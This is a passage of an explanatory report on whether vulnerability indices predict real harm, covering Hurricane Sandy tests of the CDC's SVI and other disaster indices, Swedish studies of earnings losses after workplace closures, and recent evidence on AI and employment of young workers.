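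Even within the January version, small changes to the cut-offs can produce totals that differ as much as the three published ones. The paper lists the exposure, capacity and employment of the most vulnerable occupations, so readers can recalculate the total with other cut-offs.

| Exposure cut-off | Capacity up to 0.20 | Capacity up to 0.25 | Capacity up to 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 or more (as published) | 2.3 million | 6.1 million | 7.4 million |
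| Above 0.50 | 2.1 million | 3.4 million | 4.7 million |

Raising the exposure cut-off from 0.46 to just above 0.50 removes four occupations. Three are small, but the fourth, general office clerks, has 2.5 million workers and an exposure that rounds to 0.50. The remaining total of 3.4 million workers is close to the figure in the chapter's abstract, though that may be a coincidence.

In both versions, exposure and capacity are positively correlated, about 70% of the most exposed workers have above-median capacity, and the vulnerable minority is concentrated in clerical, administrative support and assistance jobs. A labour ministry could reasonably use the index to decide that clerical workers deserve attention. It would have much less justification for using it to set a budget, because at $1,000 per vulnerable worker, the three published totals imply spending $3.3 billion, $6.1 billion or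 $7.2 billion.

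## Do climate indices predict who is harmed and who adapts?

Even if the three published totals of vulnerable US workers had agreed, the index behind them could still identify the wrong people. Only comparing the index with what happened to workers could show that. Climate researchers have run few such tests, although they have had far more disasters to study than labour economists have had waves of AI layoffs. Rufat and colleagues searched an academic database for articles from 2008 to 2017 on social vulnerability indices and hazards. Of the 116 they found, only 11 compared an index with what happened to people in a disaster.

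The search excluded titles containing "risk" or "resilience", so it missed some tests. The 11 it found are hard to combine because they measure different outcomes, including deaths, damaged homes, migration and government purchases of flooded property. One used modelled earthquake losses instead of observed ones. Only about half accounted for how severe the hazard was in each place.

### Hurricane Sandy

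Rufat and colleagues then ran their own test on the Hurricane Sandy flood, using the four models they had built from census data: SoVI, the CDC's SVI, the expert-weighted model and the five profiles. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs US disaster aid, supplied records of four kinds of harm:

- people who applied for aid, as a share of residents
- renters whose belongings the flood damaged, as a share of renter households
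- damaged homes, as a share of all homes except seasonal ones
- verified losses to buildings, divided by the tract's median house value

The researchers used relative measures because the same flood does less damage in dollars where houses are cheap. In the affected counties, 73% of tracts did not flood, so they kept only tracts in the flood zone with some recorded harm. That left 608 to 1,084 tracts, depending on the outcome.

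The three models that produce a score agreed with one another well enough to pass a loose convergence test. Their scores did not correlate significantly with the four outcomes, except that tracts the SVI rated as more vulnerable had a smaller share of affected renters.

Simple correlations ignore the water, however. A resilient tract under three metres of it may suffer more than a vulnerable tract with wet streets. Rufat and colleagues therefore estimated a regression for each index and outcome:

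ln(harm) = a + b × index score + c × maximum flood depth + error

If an index works, b is positive, meaning that more vulnerable tracts suffered more at the same depth. But neighbouring tracts tend to suffer similar harm for reasons the equation leaves out, such as a shared sea wall or type of housing, so treating them as independent overstates the strength of the evidence. The researchers found this problem in every regression and corrected for it with spatial models, which either add the harm in adjacent tracts as a predictor or allow the errors of adjacent tracts to be correlated.

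| Outcome | Tracts | SoVI | Expert-weighted model | SVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid applicants | 1,084 | More harm | More harm | No clear link |
| Affected renters | 608 | No clear link | More harm | Less harm |
| Damaged homes | 625 | More harm | More harm | Less harm |
| Property loss | 1,006 | No clear link | No clear link | Less harm |

Each cell gives the harm in tracts with higher vulnerability scores, after the corrections. Five of the 12 results have the expected sign. The US government distributes one of the indices, the SVI, to emergency planners, and all three of its significant results have the wrong sign.

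Even the five successes are fragile, because the study involved more than 100 statistical tests, and at a 1% threshold about one in a hundred will look significant by chance. Rufat and colleagues let readers choose whether to apply a threshold 100 times stricter. Only one of the five passes it, the link between the expert-weighted model and affected renters. The SVI's result for the same outcome also passes, but it has the wrong sign.

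The indices also explained little of the variation in harm. Before the spatial corrections, an index and flood depth together accounted for 6% or less of it in 11 of the 12 regressions. They accounted for 14% in the regression for the SVI and affected renters, but there the relationship was the opposite of what the index predicts. The spatial models fit much better, but mostly because harm in neighboring areas helps predict harm in a given area.

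The profile model did best. All four outcomes differed significantly among its five profiles at a given flood depth, even under the strict threshold. This test is easier to pass than the one used for the scores, because it checks only whether the averages differ, not whether they rise with vulnerability. A second analysis did check the direction, and nearly all of the model's success came from the profile with many elderly people and nursing home residents. After adjustment for flood depth and spatial effects, the coefficients imply that tracts with this profile had about four times the share of affected renters found in tracts of medium vulnerability, 2.3 times the relative property loss, and 1.6 times the rates of aid applications and damaged homes.

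The high-poverty profile barely differed from the medium one. Only its property losses were significantly higher, and that difference does not meet the strict significance threshold. The elderly tracts were clearly worse off than average ones, but the high-poverty tracts, which most people would call vulnerable, were not.

The researchers measured flood depth at the deepest point in each tract, which doesn't show how much of the tract was under water. If tracts with many older residents and empty houses tend to lie along the shore, the elderly profile's results could reflect exposure that the depth figure misses, rather than vulnerability.

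### When the same indicator means something else

SoVI has a component that combines renting with having no car, both of which suggest poverty in much of the United States. After Sandy, tracts that scored high on this component had a significantly smaller share of affected renters and fewer damaged homes. When Rufat and colleagues mapped the component, Manhattan stood out, where well-paid people rent expensive flats and take the subway. Manhattan also stood out on the SVI's housing and transport theme, which counts large apartment buildings and households without a vehicle. Tall buildings probably add to the effect, since a flood that ruins a ground-floor flat doesn't reach renters on the tenth floor.

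Country indices have the same problem. Birkmann, Jamshed and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding human vulnerability to climate change*, point out that ND-GAIN counts the share of people living on land less than five metres above sea level as a sign of sensitivity. They put this share at about 59% in the Netherlands and 9% in Bangladesh, though the Netherlands has far more money and stronger institutions to protect those people.

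An indicator can also correlate with an outcome because both are calculated using the same quantity. In the expert-weighted model, tracts with low socioeconomic status lost more property relative to house values, whereas in SoVI they lost less. Part of the first result may arise because low house prices raise both a tract's vulnerability in the weighted model and its relative loss, which the researchers calculated by dividing losses by the median house value. A tract with lower house prices could therefore score higher on both measures without suffering more damage.

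### The CDC's response

The SVI's designers at the CDC, Flanagan, Hallisey and colleagues, replied in the same journal with a commentary, *On the Validity of Validation*. Their most serious objection was to the outcome data. Applying to FEMA takes time, documents and persistence, and poor households may give up or never start. The test also left out flooded tracts with no recorded harm, where such households would be hardest to detect. Tests on workers could have the same problem, since counts of people claiming unemployment benefit miss those who don't realise they qualify.

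They also questioned the data handling. The file they received from the lead researcher, Samuel Rufat, had 1,205 tracts, while the article mentioned 3,947. That gap seems harmless, because the article says the researchers built the models on the larger area and tested them on the flooded part. A bigger worry is that the file gave a depth of zero for 201 New York tracts that FEMA's maps show under water. If the regressions used those zeros, they had the wrong flood depth for about one tract in six. But the article's summary lists 1,188 tracts with depths above zero, so the error may be in the file and not in the results.

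The two teams disagree about Manhattan because they mean different things by vulnerability. Flanagan and colleagues think that a dense district of high-rises with few cars is vulnerable, and they cite the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both teams can be right about different harms, since a high-rise whose residents have no cars is hard to evacuate but easy to keep dry. Flanagan and colleagues were also unsurprised that the SVI was lower where more homes were damaged, because expensive houses stand on the seafront and the storm hit the coast first. That explains the result, but a planner who used the index to send repair crews to the highest-scoring tracts would still have sent them to the wrong places.

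Flanagan and colleagues defended the SVI mostly by explaining how officials should use it. The database includes raw counts, such as the number of households without a vehicle, so a planner can work out how many buses an evacuation needs without relying on the overall score to predict anything. They conceded that the SVI had failed to identify the most vulnerable people in the Sandy study, but warned against concluding from a single event that it was poor everywhere.

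Rufat, Tate and colleagues (2020) replied in *Answer to the CDC: Validation Must Precede Promotion*. The abstract presents the CDC's commentary as agreeing with the original findings and conclusions. It quotes the CDC's admission but cuts the words that limited it to the outcomes used in the study. The critics had a point, though, that the SVI was promoted before it was validated. The CDC later counted 28 states and the District of Columbia that had used the index, alone or with other methods, to distribute COVID-19 tests or vaccines.

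### The CDC's own assessment

CDC/ATSDR published a longer defence of the SVI in May 2024. *A Validity Assessment of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention* concludes that the index "performs favorably" overall, with weaknesses in sudden extreme events. Much of the supporting evidence does not involve harm. One test found almost no correlation between scores and a tract's land area, which is reassuring but only weak evidence that the index works. The assessment also argues that the index appears, on its face, to measure vulnerability. Studies that compare scores with what happened to people are more informative.

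| Event | What the researchers compared | Result for the SVI |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | Return of mail delivery | Slower in tracts with high socioeconomic vulnerability, even after only moderate flooding |
| Hurricane Sandy, 2012 | HIV testing rates | Testing fell more in vulnerable areas, but physical damage seemed to matter more |
| Hurricane Sandy, 2012 | Deaths | No significant link |
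| Tornadoes in the South, 2011 | Deaths | No evidence that vulnerability changed the risk |
| Air pollution | Emergency treatment for asthma | Predicted the rates, more strongly in some counties than others |
| Extreme heat in Georgia | Deaths and emergency visits | Both rose with the score |

The heat result is the clearest. Across Georgia's counties, a 10% rise in the SVI ranking was associated with 31% more heat deaths (95% confidence interval 16% to 47%) and 18% more emergency visits. CDC staff wrote the study, but the interval is well above zero.

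The claim that the SVI performs well in recovery rests on much thinner evidence, one study of mail delivery and one of HIV tests. The Katrina comparison was originally made by eye on a map. Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues (2016), in *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters*, note that the designers had said they lacked the data for a quantitative analysis. CDC/ATSDR cites Rufat and colleagues' article, but its summary of results omits the article's findings, which were the least favourable available. The assessment also covers only versions of the index from before the agency's 2020 revision.

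### Five indices and 67,000 local disasters

A single hurricane can be unusual. Bakkensen and colleagues used a much larger sample: more than 67,000 county-events, each of them one disaster in one county, in ten southeastern states from 2000 to 2012. Together these caused over $170 billion in direct property losses and 3,394 deaths. The team tested the SVI, SoVI and three indices of resilience, which score the ability to withstand and recover and so should be lower where harm is greater. Their equation for damage was:

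ln(loss) = β₀ + β₁ × index + β₂ × ln(capital) + β₃ × ln(magnitude) + β₄ × ln(risk rate) + error

Capital is the estimated value of what stood in the county, magnitude is the event's strength on a scale from 0 to 1, and the risk rate is the number of disasters in the county over the period. For deaths, the study replaced capital with population density and left out magnitude. It also counted how often each county received a federal disaster declaration, which makes aid possible.

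| Index | Number of indicators | Damage | Deaths | Declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Resilience Index for Communities (BRIC) | 36 | Wrong sign | No clear link | Wrong sign |
| Community Disaster Resilience Index (CDRI) | 75 | As expected | As expected | No clear link |
| Resilience Capacity Index (RCI) | 12 | As expected | As expected | No clear link |
| SoVI | 11 factors | As expected | No clear link | As expected |
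| SVI | 15 | As expected | As expected | Wrong sign |

Four of the five indices had the expected relationship with damage, a better record than in the Sandy study. Bakkensen and colleagues consider disaster declarations the least reliable outcome because politics influences them. The SVI's results for deaths and declarations are weak, significant only at the 10% level.

With samples of up to 41,916 events, however, even small effects can be statistically significant. Multiplying the SVI's coefficient by the standard deviation of county scores implies that a county one standard deviation more vulnerable suffered about 10% more damage from a comparable disaster. An event twice as strong caused about 2.4 times as much damage. The regressions explained at most 10% of the variation in damage, even with magnitude and capital included. So the SVI could slightly improve a forecast of average losses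 over thousands of events, but it would be a poor guide to which county will suffer most in the next disaster.

The results also show that a convergence test, which checks whether indices agree, is weak evidence that an index predicts harm. BRIC and CDRI were the most highly correlated pair of indices, at 0.81 across the counties they share. Yet counties with higher CDRI scores suffered less damage, as they should, while counties with higher BRIC scores suffered more. A government that had checked BRIC only against CDRI would have felt reassured and chosen the wrong index. The comparison isn't exact, because the indices cover different sets of counties, but higher BRIC scores were still associated with more damage after removing capital from the regression or changing most other details.

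Another weakness is that RCI uses data from 2009 and 2010, after most of the disasters it was meant to explain. A county that lost jobs and residents in 2005 would look less resilient in 2010, so the index would seem to predict damage that had actually lowered the score.

### Tests across countries

Birkmann and colleagues tested the vulnerability parts of two country indices, INFORM and the WorldRiskIndex, against deaths from floods, droughts and storms between 2010 and 2019. Deaths per event were 15 times higher in highly vulnerable countries than in those with low vulnerability. This is by far the largest contrast in any of the tests, and it fits the long-standing view that poverty and weak institutions make disasters deadlier.

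This comparison is also the least controlled. Birkmann and colleagues did not adjust for the strength of each event or the number of people in its path, and they used index data from 2019, the end of the decade in which the deaths occurred. The INFORM score also partly contains the outcome, because one of its indicators is the share of people affected by recent disasters, which comes from the same database as the deaths. This probably explains little of the gap, since INFORM has about 30 indicators.

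A 15-fold difference between groups of countries is useful to an aid agency choosing between them, but much less useful for comparing occupations within one rich country.

### Newer work on validation

Expert bodies now routinely call for testing indices against outcomes. *Constructing Valid Geospatial Tools for Environmental Justice* (2024), a report by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, treats comparison with real-world observations as part of building any composite tool.

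The word "validation" covers very different checks. In *Validating the Social Vulnerability Index for alternative geographies in the United States*, Ng, Zhang and Kowal calculated the SVI for ZIP codes as well as counties for the years 2016 to 2022. They aimed to validate the method for areas other than counties, follow trends and show how the scores could enrich health insurance data. Predicting disaster losses was not one of their aims, though the title could easily lead a reader to think it was.

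According to a study by Jawata Saba and Kevin Ash, summarised in Risk and Resilience Hub's *Preparedness* (2026), most vulnerability indices, including the SVI, ignore sampling error in the census survey behind them. If a tract's poverty rate is 20% in the survey but could plausibly be 12% or 28%, its score is partly noise, and noise weakens any correlation with harm. Some of the poor results for small areas may therefore reflect imprecise data rather than a flaw in the indices' approach.

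### What the successful tests had in common

How well an index predicts harm seems to depend on the severity of the hazard. The SVI tracked deaths from heat and treatment for asthma but not deaths from tornadoes or from Sandy. A heatwave reaches everyone in a county, and whether a person dies depends on age, health, housing and whether somebody checks on them, which are roughly the things the index measures. Deaths from a tornado depend more on who is in its path. CDC/ATSDR suggests that an extreme event can make a whole community about equally vulnerable, which agrees with the IPCC's finding that vulnerability explains more of the harm in milder and more frequent events.

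The indices also did better in tests when their indicators could plausibly cause the outcome. Rufat and colleagues recommend completing the sentence "If you are more vulnerable, then …" before choosing an outcome. In the Sandy study, the models fitted aid applications best and property losses worst. Damage to a building depends mostly on the water and the construction, whereas the need for outside help depends on the household. For workers, the sentence would have to end with something like "then your earnings fall further after a layoff". Ending it with "then you are more likely to be laid off" would test an adaptive capacity index on something it does not measure.

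A narrow purpose probably helps too. CDRI's builders designed it for counties on and near the Gulf Coast, and they sorted the indicators by the phases of a disaster, from mitigation to recovery. The index had the expected relationship with both damage and deaths in every variation that Bakkensen and colleagues tried. But its builders had already compared it with losses and deaths in that region, and the new test covered only 143 counties, so its lead over national indices may come partly from being tested where it was developed.

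Evidence is mixed on whether the indices predict better with finer data, even though county averages hide poor streets beside rich ones. Among the 11 earlier tests, a survey of households after a river flood found a correlation of 0.75 between vulnerability and deaths, though it did not measure how badly each home was flooded. A study of census tracts after Katrina found a correlation of only −0.3 between SoVI and the rate at which residents returned. The SVI was related to damage in the expected direction across southeastern counties but in the opposite direction across tracts in New York and New Jersey. Finer data seem to help only if the indicators still mean the same thing at that level, which they did not in Manhattan.

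There are few tests, and they differ in hazard, outcome, scale and method all at once, so nobody can say how much each factor affects the results. The variety does count against the common practice of building a general index, testing it once on whatever data are available and then using it for every purpose.

### Does capacity turn into action?

All of these tests concern harm, but the concept of adaptive capacity also assumes that people who have the means to adjust will use them. A. R. Siders's 2019 synthesis calls research on adaptive capacity a "fragmented field" in its title. *Between adaptive capacity and action* (Mortreux, O'Neill and Barnett, 2020) cites several researchers, including Siders, who doubt that a measure of capacity shows whether people will adapt.

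Mortreux and colleagues studied Mount Dandenong, a township of about 1,200 people on a forested mountain 35 kilometres from central Melbourne, because the link between capacity and action should be easy to find there. The fire authority gives the township its highest risk rating, and wildfires in the state of Victoria had killed 173 people in 2009. Residents were richer and much better educated than the average Australian, and the fire service had given them plenty of advice. Australian rules let them stay at home during a fire, so preparation was largely up to them. If capacity doesn't lead to action there, it is unlikely to do so in places with less money, education and advice.

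The researchers delivered a survey to all 489 households before the 2012–13 fire season, and 98 returned it. They scored each household from 1 to 3 on wealth, social ties, knowledge, skills and health, for a total between 5 and 15. They then interviewed 39 of the households at the height of the season and toured the properties, which let them correct for people exaggerating or playing down what they had done. To guide their assessment, they used a list of 38 actions that included clearing leaves from gutters, keeping a water pump, writing a fire plan with a clear trigger for leaving, and holding enough insurance. They gave each household 0 to 2 points in each of three categories, which were property preparation, the fire plan, and strategic steps such as insurance, for a total between 0 and 6.

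People with high capacity were not clearly better prepared. In the interviews, whether people used their capacity seemed to depend on their attitude to risk, their experience of it, and what they expected the authorities to do. For example, a household that expects a fire engine to come has less reason to buy a pump, even if it can easily afford one.

The study covered only 39 households in Mount Dandenong, a prosperous suburb. Most households in such a place have a fair amount of capacity, and the narrow range of scores makes any correlation harder to detect. A comparison with a poor township might have shown a strong effect of money. The households also volunteered for an interview about wildfire, so they were probably more interested in the subject than their neighbours. Still, the result resembles findings from very different places. Mortreux and colleagues cite research in South India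 showing that the most vulnerable fishing households were those least willing to adopt new practices, not the poorest. They also describe how political resistance and divided responsibilities held back adaptation in Norway and the United States, even though both countries have plenty of resources.

Some parts of adaptive capacity do seem to be associated with action. In an island fishing community, households with social ties to others who were changing their livelihoods were more likely to change their own, according to the researchers' plain-language summary on TheScienceBreaker. They add that this could be because similar people tend to form ties with each other. Social ties also differ from savings because they can provide an example to follow as well as practical help.

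The index of US workers measures only their means to adapt. A clerk with savings, transferable skills and a dense local job market gets the same high score whether she looks for other work at the first sign of automation or waits for her old job to return. If experience matters as much as it seemed to on Mount Dandenong, people who have never lost a job may be the slowest to respond, and many of them will have high scores.

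### How far one strength makes up for another

Yohe and Tol's early method assumed that the weakest of eight determinants limits what a society can do. They later tested this assumption in Tol and Yohe (2007), estimating an equation that could range from counting only the weakest determinant to letting any determinant replace any other at a constant rate.

A general formula for two factors, x and y, shows what lies between:

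capacity = [(x^r + y^r) ÷ 2]^(1/r)

When r is 1, this is the ordinary average. As r approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as r falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lower of the two scores. For a worker with 0.9 for savings and 0.1 for transferable skills:

| Value of r | Capacity | How far savings make up for skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Fully, at a constant rate |
| Close to 0 | 0.30 | Partly |
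| −1 | 0.18 | Only a little |
| Minus infinity | 0.10 | Not at all |

Most index builders choose by convention how to combine factors into a score. Tol and Yohe instead estimated this from data on countries, and the result differed by type of harm. For deaths in natural disasters, infant mortality and access to treated drinking water, the weakest factor mattered a great deal. Other factors could compensate for it, but with increasing difficulty. For life expectancy, sanitation and nutrition, the factors combined almost as a simple average. The factors that mattered also differed from one risk to another.

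These results are about countries and don't show which value of r fits displaced workers, but they suggest that using a single value for every harm may be a mistake.

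## Do measures of worker vulnerability predict who loses most from job loss?

Tol and Yohe had to work with country averages, but labour economists can follow individuals. In Sweden, for example, government registers record each person's earnings and workplace every year. When a workplace closes, a researcher can identify everyone who worked there and compare their earnings before the closure with their earnings over the next ten years.

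Registers that track workers after an employer closes allow a cleaner test of vulnerability measures than most disaster researchers can run. Everyone on the payroll has lost a job, and the registers include people who never ask for help. After Hurricane Sandy, researchers had only a rough measure of how badly the flood hit each neighbourhood, and aid records missed people who never applied. Closures also avoid a problem with ordinary layoffs, in which an employer may pick the weakest performers, whose pay might have stagnated anyway.

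### Who lost most in 21,000 Swedish closures

The March 2026 version of Athey and colleagues' paper covers about 180,000 people who lost their jobs in 21,000 workplace closures between 1997 and 2014. The team counted a workplace as closed if it disappeared or lost at least 90% of its staff. They left out cases where 30% or more of the staff moved together to one new workplace, since these were probably reorganisations. They included only people aged 24 to 60 who had at least three years in the job.

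They matched each displaced worker with three similar workers whose workplaces stayed open. In the year after a closure, the displaced workers earned 24% less than their matches, and after ten years they still earned 8% less. About 13% had no earnings in the first year, compared with 3% of the matched workers. The comparison would be misleading if the two groups differed in ways the registers don't record. As a check, they also compared the displaced workers with workers whose workplaces closed two years later, and the results hardly changed.

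These averages hide large differences. For a worker with characteristics x, the quantity of interest is

effect(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Y(1) is the worker's earnings in the year after a closure, and Y(0) is what the same person would have earned if the workplace had stayed open. Both are shares of earnings in the year before. X covers age, schooling, job tenure, industry trends, local unemployment and many other characteristics. Nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for one person, so the team estimated the effect with a causal forest, which they built in these steps:

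1. Remove the part of each person's earnings, and of their chance of displacement, that their characteristics would predict anyway.
2. Take a random half of the workers and split them in two on one characteristic, such as age above or below 50. From a random selection of characteristics, choose the split that makes the losses on the two sides differ most.
3. Split each side again in the same way until the groups are small. The result is a "tree".
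4. Choose the splits with some of the workers and measure each group's loss with the others, so that a chance pattern does not count twice.
5. Grow 2,000 trees from different random samples and combine them.

The team divided the closures into five batches and predicted the losses in each batch with a forest built from the other four. They then ranked workers by predicted loss and measured what happened to them. This is a full outcome test because each worker's prediction came from a forest built without that worker's own closure.

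The tenth of workers predicted to lose most lost 46% of their earnings in the first year, compared with 5.9% for the tenth predicted to lose least. Over seven years, the two groups lost the equivalent of 1.98 and 0.36 years of their former pay. The ranking also held for people who lost their jobs in 2015 and 2016, after the period covered by the forest's training data. The forest underestimated the gap between the groups, so it works better for ranking workers than for forecasting how much each will lose.

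The hardest-hit workers tended to be older, with less schooling, longer tenure and more routine jobs. They were more likely to work in manufacturing and to live in sparsely populated areas with high unemployment. Many of them stopped working altogether, while workers in the middle of the ranking more often moved to lower-paid jobs. In every group, closures had almost no effect on whether people moved to another part of the country for work.

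Weak local labour markets also widened the gaps between workers. Workers whose own characteristics predicted small losses did fairly well in any market, but those with large predicted losses did much worse where the market was weak. In extreme weather, by contrast, vulnerability explains less of the harm as the event becomes more severe. The Swedish finding may not extend to a collapse in demand for a whole occupation, which would be a much more severe shock than a weak local market.

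### Large differences among similar people

Age and schooling each mattered even after accounting for the other. Young graduates lost less than 10% of their earnings, while the oldest workers who had not finished upper secondary school lost more than 40%. Athey and colleagues then divided the workers into 80 groups by age and schooling and used the forest to rank people within each group. In nearly every group, it identified a quarter of workers who lost more than 30% and another quarter who lost less than 15%. The hardest-hit quarter of 30-year-old graduates lost more than the least-hit quarter of 55-year-olds who had only compulsory schooling.

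Losses also varied among colleagues who lost their jobs in the same workplace closure. The worst-hit tenth at each workplace lost 40% on average, and the least-hit tenth lost 12%.

An index of occupations gives everyone in an occupation the same score, whether they are 25 or 60. The 80 Swedish groups are in some ways more uniform than an occupation, yet their members' losses still differed widely. Occupation carries information that age and schooling lack, such as how routine the work is. But an occupation index can explain at most the share of the variation in losses that lies between occupations. If that share were 20%, even perfect occupation scores would leave 80% of the variation unexplained.

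The Swedish team also tested how well simple rules find the people who lose most. For each rule, they measured the average first-year loss among the workers it selected, using the fifth of closures they had set aside from the start.

| Rule for selecting workers | Loss among the first 5% selected | Loss among the first 25% selected |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22% | 22% |
| Manufacturing workers, at random | 33% | 33% |
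| Oldest first | 43% | 33% |
| Oldest or least educated manufacturing workers first | 46% | 36% |
| Full causal forest | 50% | 40% |

Choosing the oldest workers achieved about three quarters of the forest's improvement over random selection for the smaller group, and about three fifths for the larger one. The best rule with only two characteristics combined age with routine work. When the programme could cover about a tenth of the workers, this rule selected everyone over 59, plus those aged 51 to 58 in very routine jobs. Athey and colleagues stress that simple rules fall well short of the forest, but the results also show that age alone achieves much of the improvement, so an index needs to do better than age to justify its cost.

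The Swedish results are partly encouraging for the US index, because age and population density, two of its four components, were among the strongest predictors of losses. But the measures from the Swedish registers did not include savings, the component that contributes most to the index's correlation with AI exposure. The best two-variable rule uses routine work, which Manning and Aguirre include only in their robustness checks. Industry decline, another strong predictor in Sweden, enters their index only through the growth forecasts used for skill transferability.

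The ranking also depends on whether loss is measured in earnings or disposable income. For the tenth with the largest earnings losses, taxes, benefits and other household members' income offset 71% of the fall, compared with around 50% for the better-off half of the ranking. When Athey and colleagues built a separate forest for disposable income, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.37 with the predictions for earnings. Workers who are badly placed to find work may therefore not be those whose household budgets suffer most. The protection weakened over time because many Swedish benefit limits stayed fixed in money terms while wages rose.

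### Exposure does not always reduce demand

Papanikolaou raised a more basic objection in his comments on a September 2025 draft of the US index, which was that a score for how AI might affect an occupation's tasks does not show whether employers will need fewer people to do the job. Automatic telephone switching replaced nearly everything operators did, so their jobs disappeared. But software that fills in economists' expense reports gives them more time for economics, which could make it worthwhile to hire more of them.

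He draws here on a 2025 paper he wrote with Menaka Hampole and two others. In their model, demand for an occupation falls as the average AI exposure of its tasks rises. It falls less when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can shift their time to the others. When AI makes a firm more productive, the firm may also hire more people, including in occupations that AI barely affects. In their US data, firms that adopted AI increased total employment, and relative demand for highly exposed, high-wage occupations rose modestly.

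The exposure score β in the US index is an average across an occupation's tasks, so it doesn't show how exposure is distributed among them. An occupation would have a β of 0.5 if AI could speed up every task, but only with additional software. Another would have the same β if a chatbot alone could speed up half the tasks and AI could not speed up the rest. By Hampole and colleagues' reasoning, workers in the second occupation could shift their time to the unexposed tasks, while workers in the first would have no such tasks.

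In the January 2026 paper, Manning and Aguirre address the objection in their wording by calling exposure at best "necessary but not sufficient" for displacement. But their count of 6.1 million vulnerable workers still relies on average exposure, and accounting for concentration could move occupations into or out of the group.

### Losing out while an occupation grows

Papanikolaou also objected that an occupation can prosper while the people already in it lose out. Employers may hire more staff but want skills that the existing workers lack. When offices adopted computers, for example, productivity rose, but people who never learned to use them fell behind.

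His main evidence comes from research on US earnings between 1980 and 2010. In *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupations' tasks. They treated inventions related to routine tasks as mostly labour-saving and those related to non-routine tasks as mostly labour-augmenting, meaning that the inventions help people do the work. They then linked both kinds to workers' earnings records.

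Labour-saving technology reduced earnings for exposed workers of all ages, in both manual and office jobs. Labour-augmenting technology raised employment, and newcomers earned more, but the earnings of people already in the occupation fell, mainly among older, better-paid and white-collar workers. More than half of the losses the study measured came from people who changed employers and took a large cut in earnings at the same time.

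This complicates the index's treatment of age. Manning and Aguirre cite the study by Kogan and colleagues as evidence that older workers adapt less well, noting a gap of 1.7 percentage points between the age groups' earnings effects. But that gap comes from labour-augmenting technology. If AI mostly replaces clerical work instead of improving it, the study's finding of losses at every age is more relevant, and an occupation's share of older workers would do little to predict who suffers.

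Papanikolaou also wanted the index's weights to come from evidence. The Swedish forest model can't provide them directly because it has no data on savings and measures skills differently. A US study with data on all four components could provide them.

### Jobs and AI up to late 2026

These studies describe past job losses and past technologies. Evidence on AI itself is now accumulating, and much of it concerns young workers.

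The most detailed US data come from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these data in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to track between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. Their August 2026 revision extends the data to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by β, the exposure score that the US index also uses.

Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%, so there was no sign of mass displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three:

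0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace. The shortfall was 15% in data up to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Separations, which include resignations and layoffs, fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. The employment declines were concentrated in occupations where people used Anthropic's Claude models mostly to automate tasks.

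Researchers still dispute how much of this AI caused. According to a Brookings review, Iscenko and Millet found that job postings in exposed occupations had started falling in 2022, before ChatGPT, as interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that higher rates were a poor explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. The August revision supports their reply, since the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths remained about 18 percentage points after accounting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

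Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation mattered much more, halving the gap to about 9 points. Adding interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. These results are hard to interpret because exposed jobs tend to require degrees. Graduates may be struggling for other reasons, or AI may be affecting them because it does the kind of work they do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

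Public data show a similar pattern, but it also appeared in earlier downturns. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses government records from 21 states to compare the years up to the end of 2025 with two earlier recessions and their aftermaths, applying the same exposure scores to industries in all three periods. The table converts the paper's results to percentages.

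| Change in employment | 2001 recession | 2008–09 recession | Recent period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Extra decline for young workers in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

The last row compares the gap between exposed and other industries for young workers with the same gap for older workers. The difference is nearly the same in each period, even though generative AI did not exist in the first two. Young workers in exposed industries may simply be the first to suffer when hiring slows. But exposed industries also cut older workers in the earlier downturns, and this time they apparently did not, although that estimate is imprecise. This is consistent with employers keeping experienced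 staff and no longer recruiting beginners, whatever the cause.

Meng and Chen also examined a national household survey up to September 2026. The equivalent extra decline was about 12% from July 2025, after almost none in the preceding two and a half years. But the number of young people in exposed occupations hardly changed, while the number in other occupations grew by about 8%. When they weighted every combination of occupation and state equally, the estimate shrank to 2%, too small to distinguish from zero.

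Studies of the whole workforce disagree more. The Brookings review found the evidence inconclusive. It cites Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who found that unemployment rose less in more exposed occupations. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Dominski and Lee with the opposite result, in which employment fell in highly exposed occupations between early 2023 and early 2025. That study used the same household survey but a different exposure score, which tracks improvements in AI. In Europe, *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) finds faster employment growth in more exposed occupations, although it compares only nine very broad groups. A US study by Hartley and colleagues, highlighted in Marginal Revolution's *More optimistic results on AI and job markets* (September 2026), found widespread AI use but no substantial aggregate disruption yet.

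The choice of exposure score may explain part of the disagreement. Lund and colleagues report that Frank and colleagues found no single score that predicted unemployment risk well, but that a weighted combination of five established frameworks explained about 30% of the variation between occupations. The US index relies on one score, so its group of highly exposed workers might be different with a better measure of the risk.

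### An index that marks down only older workers

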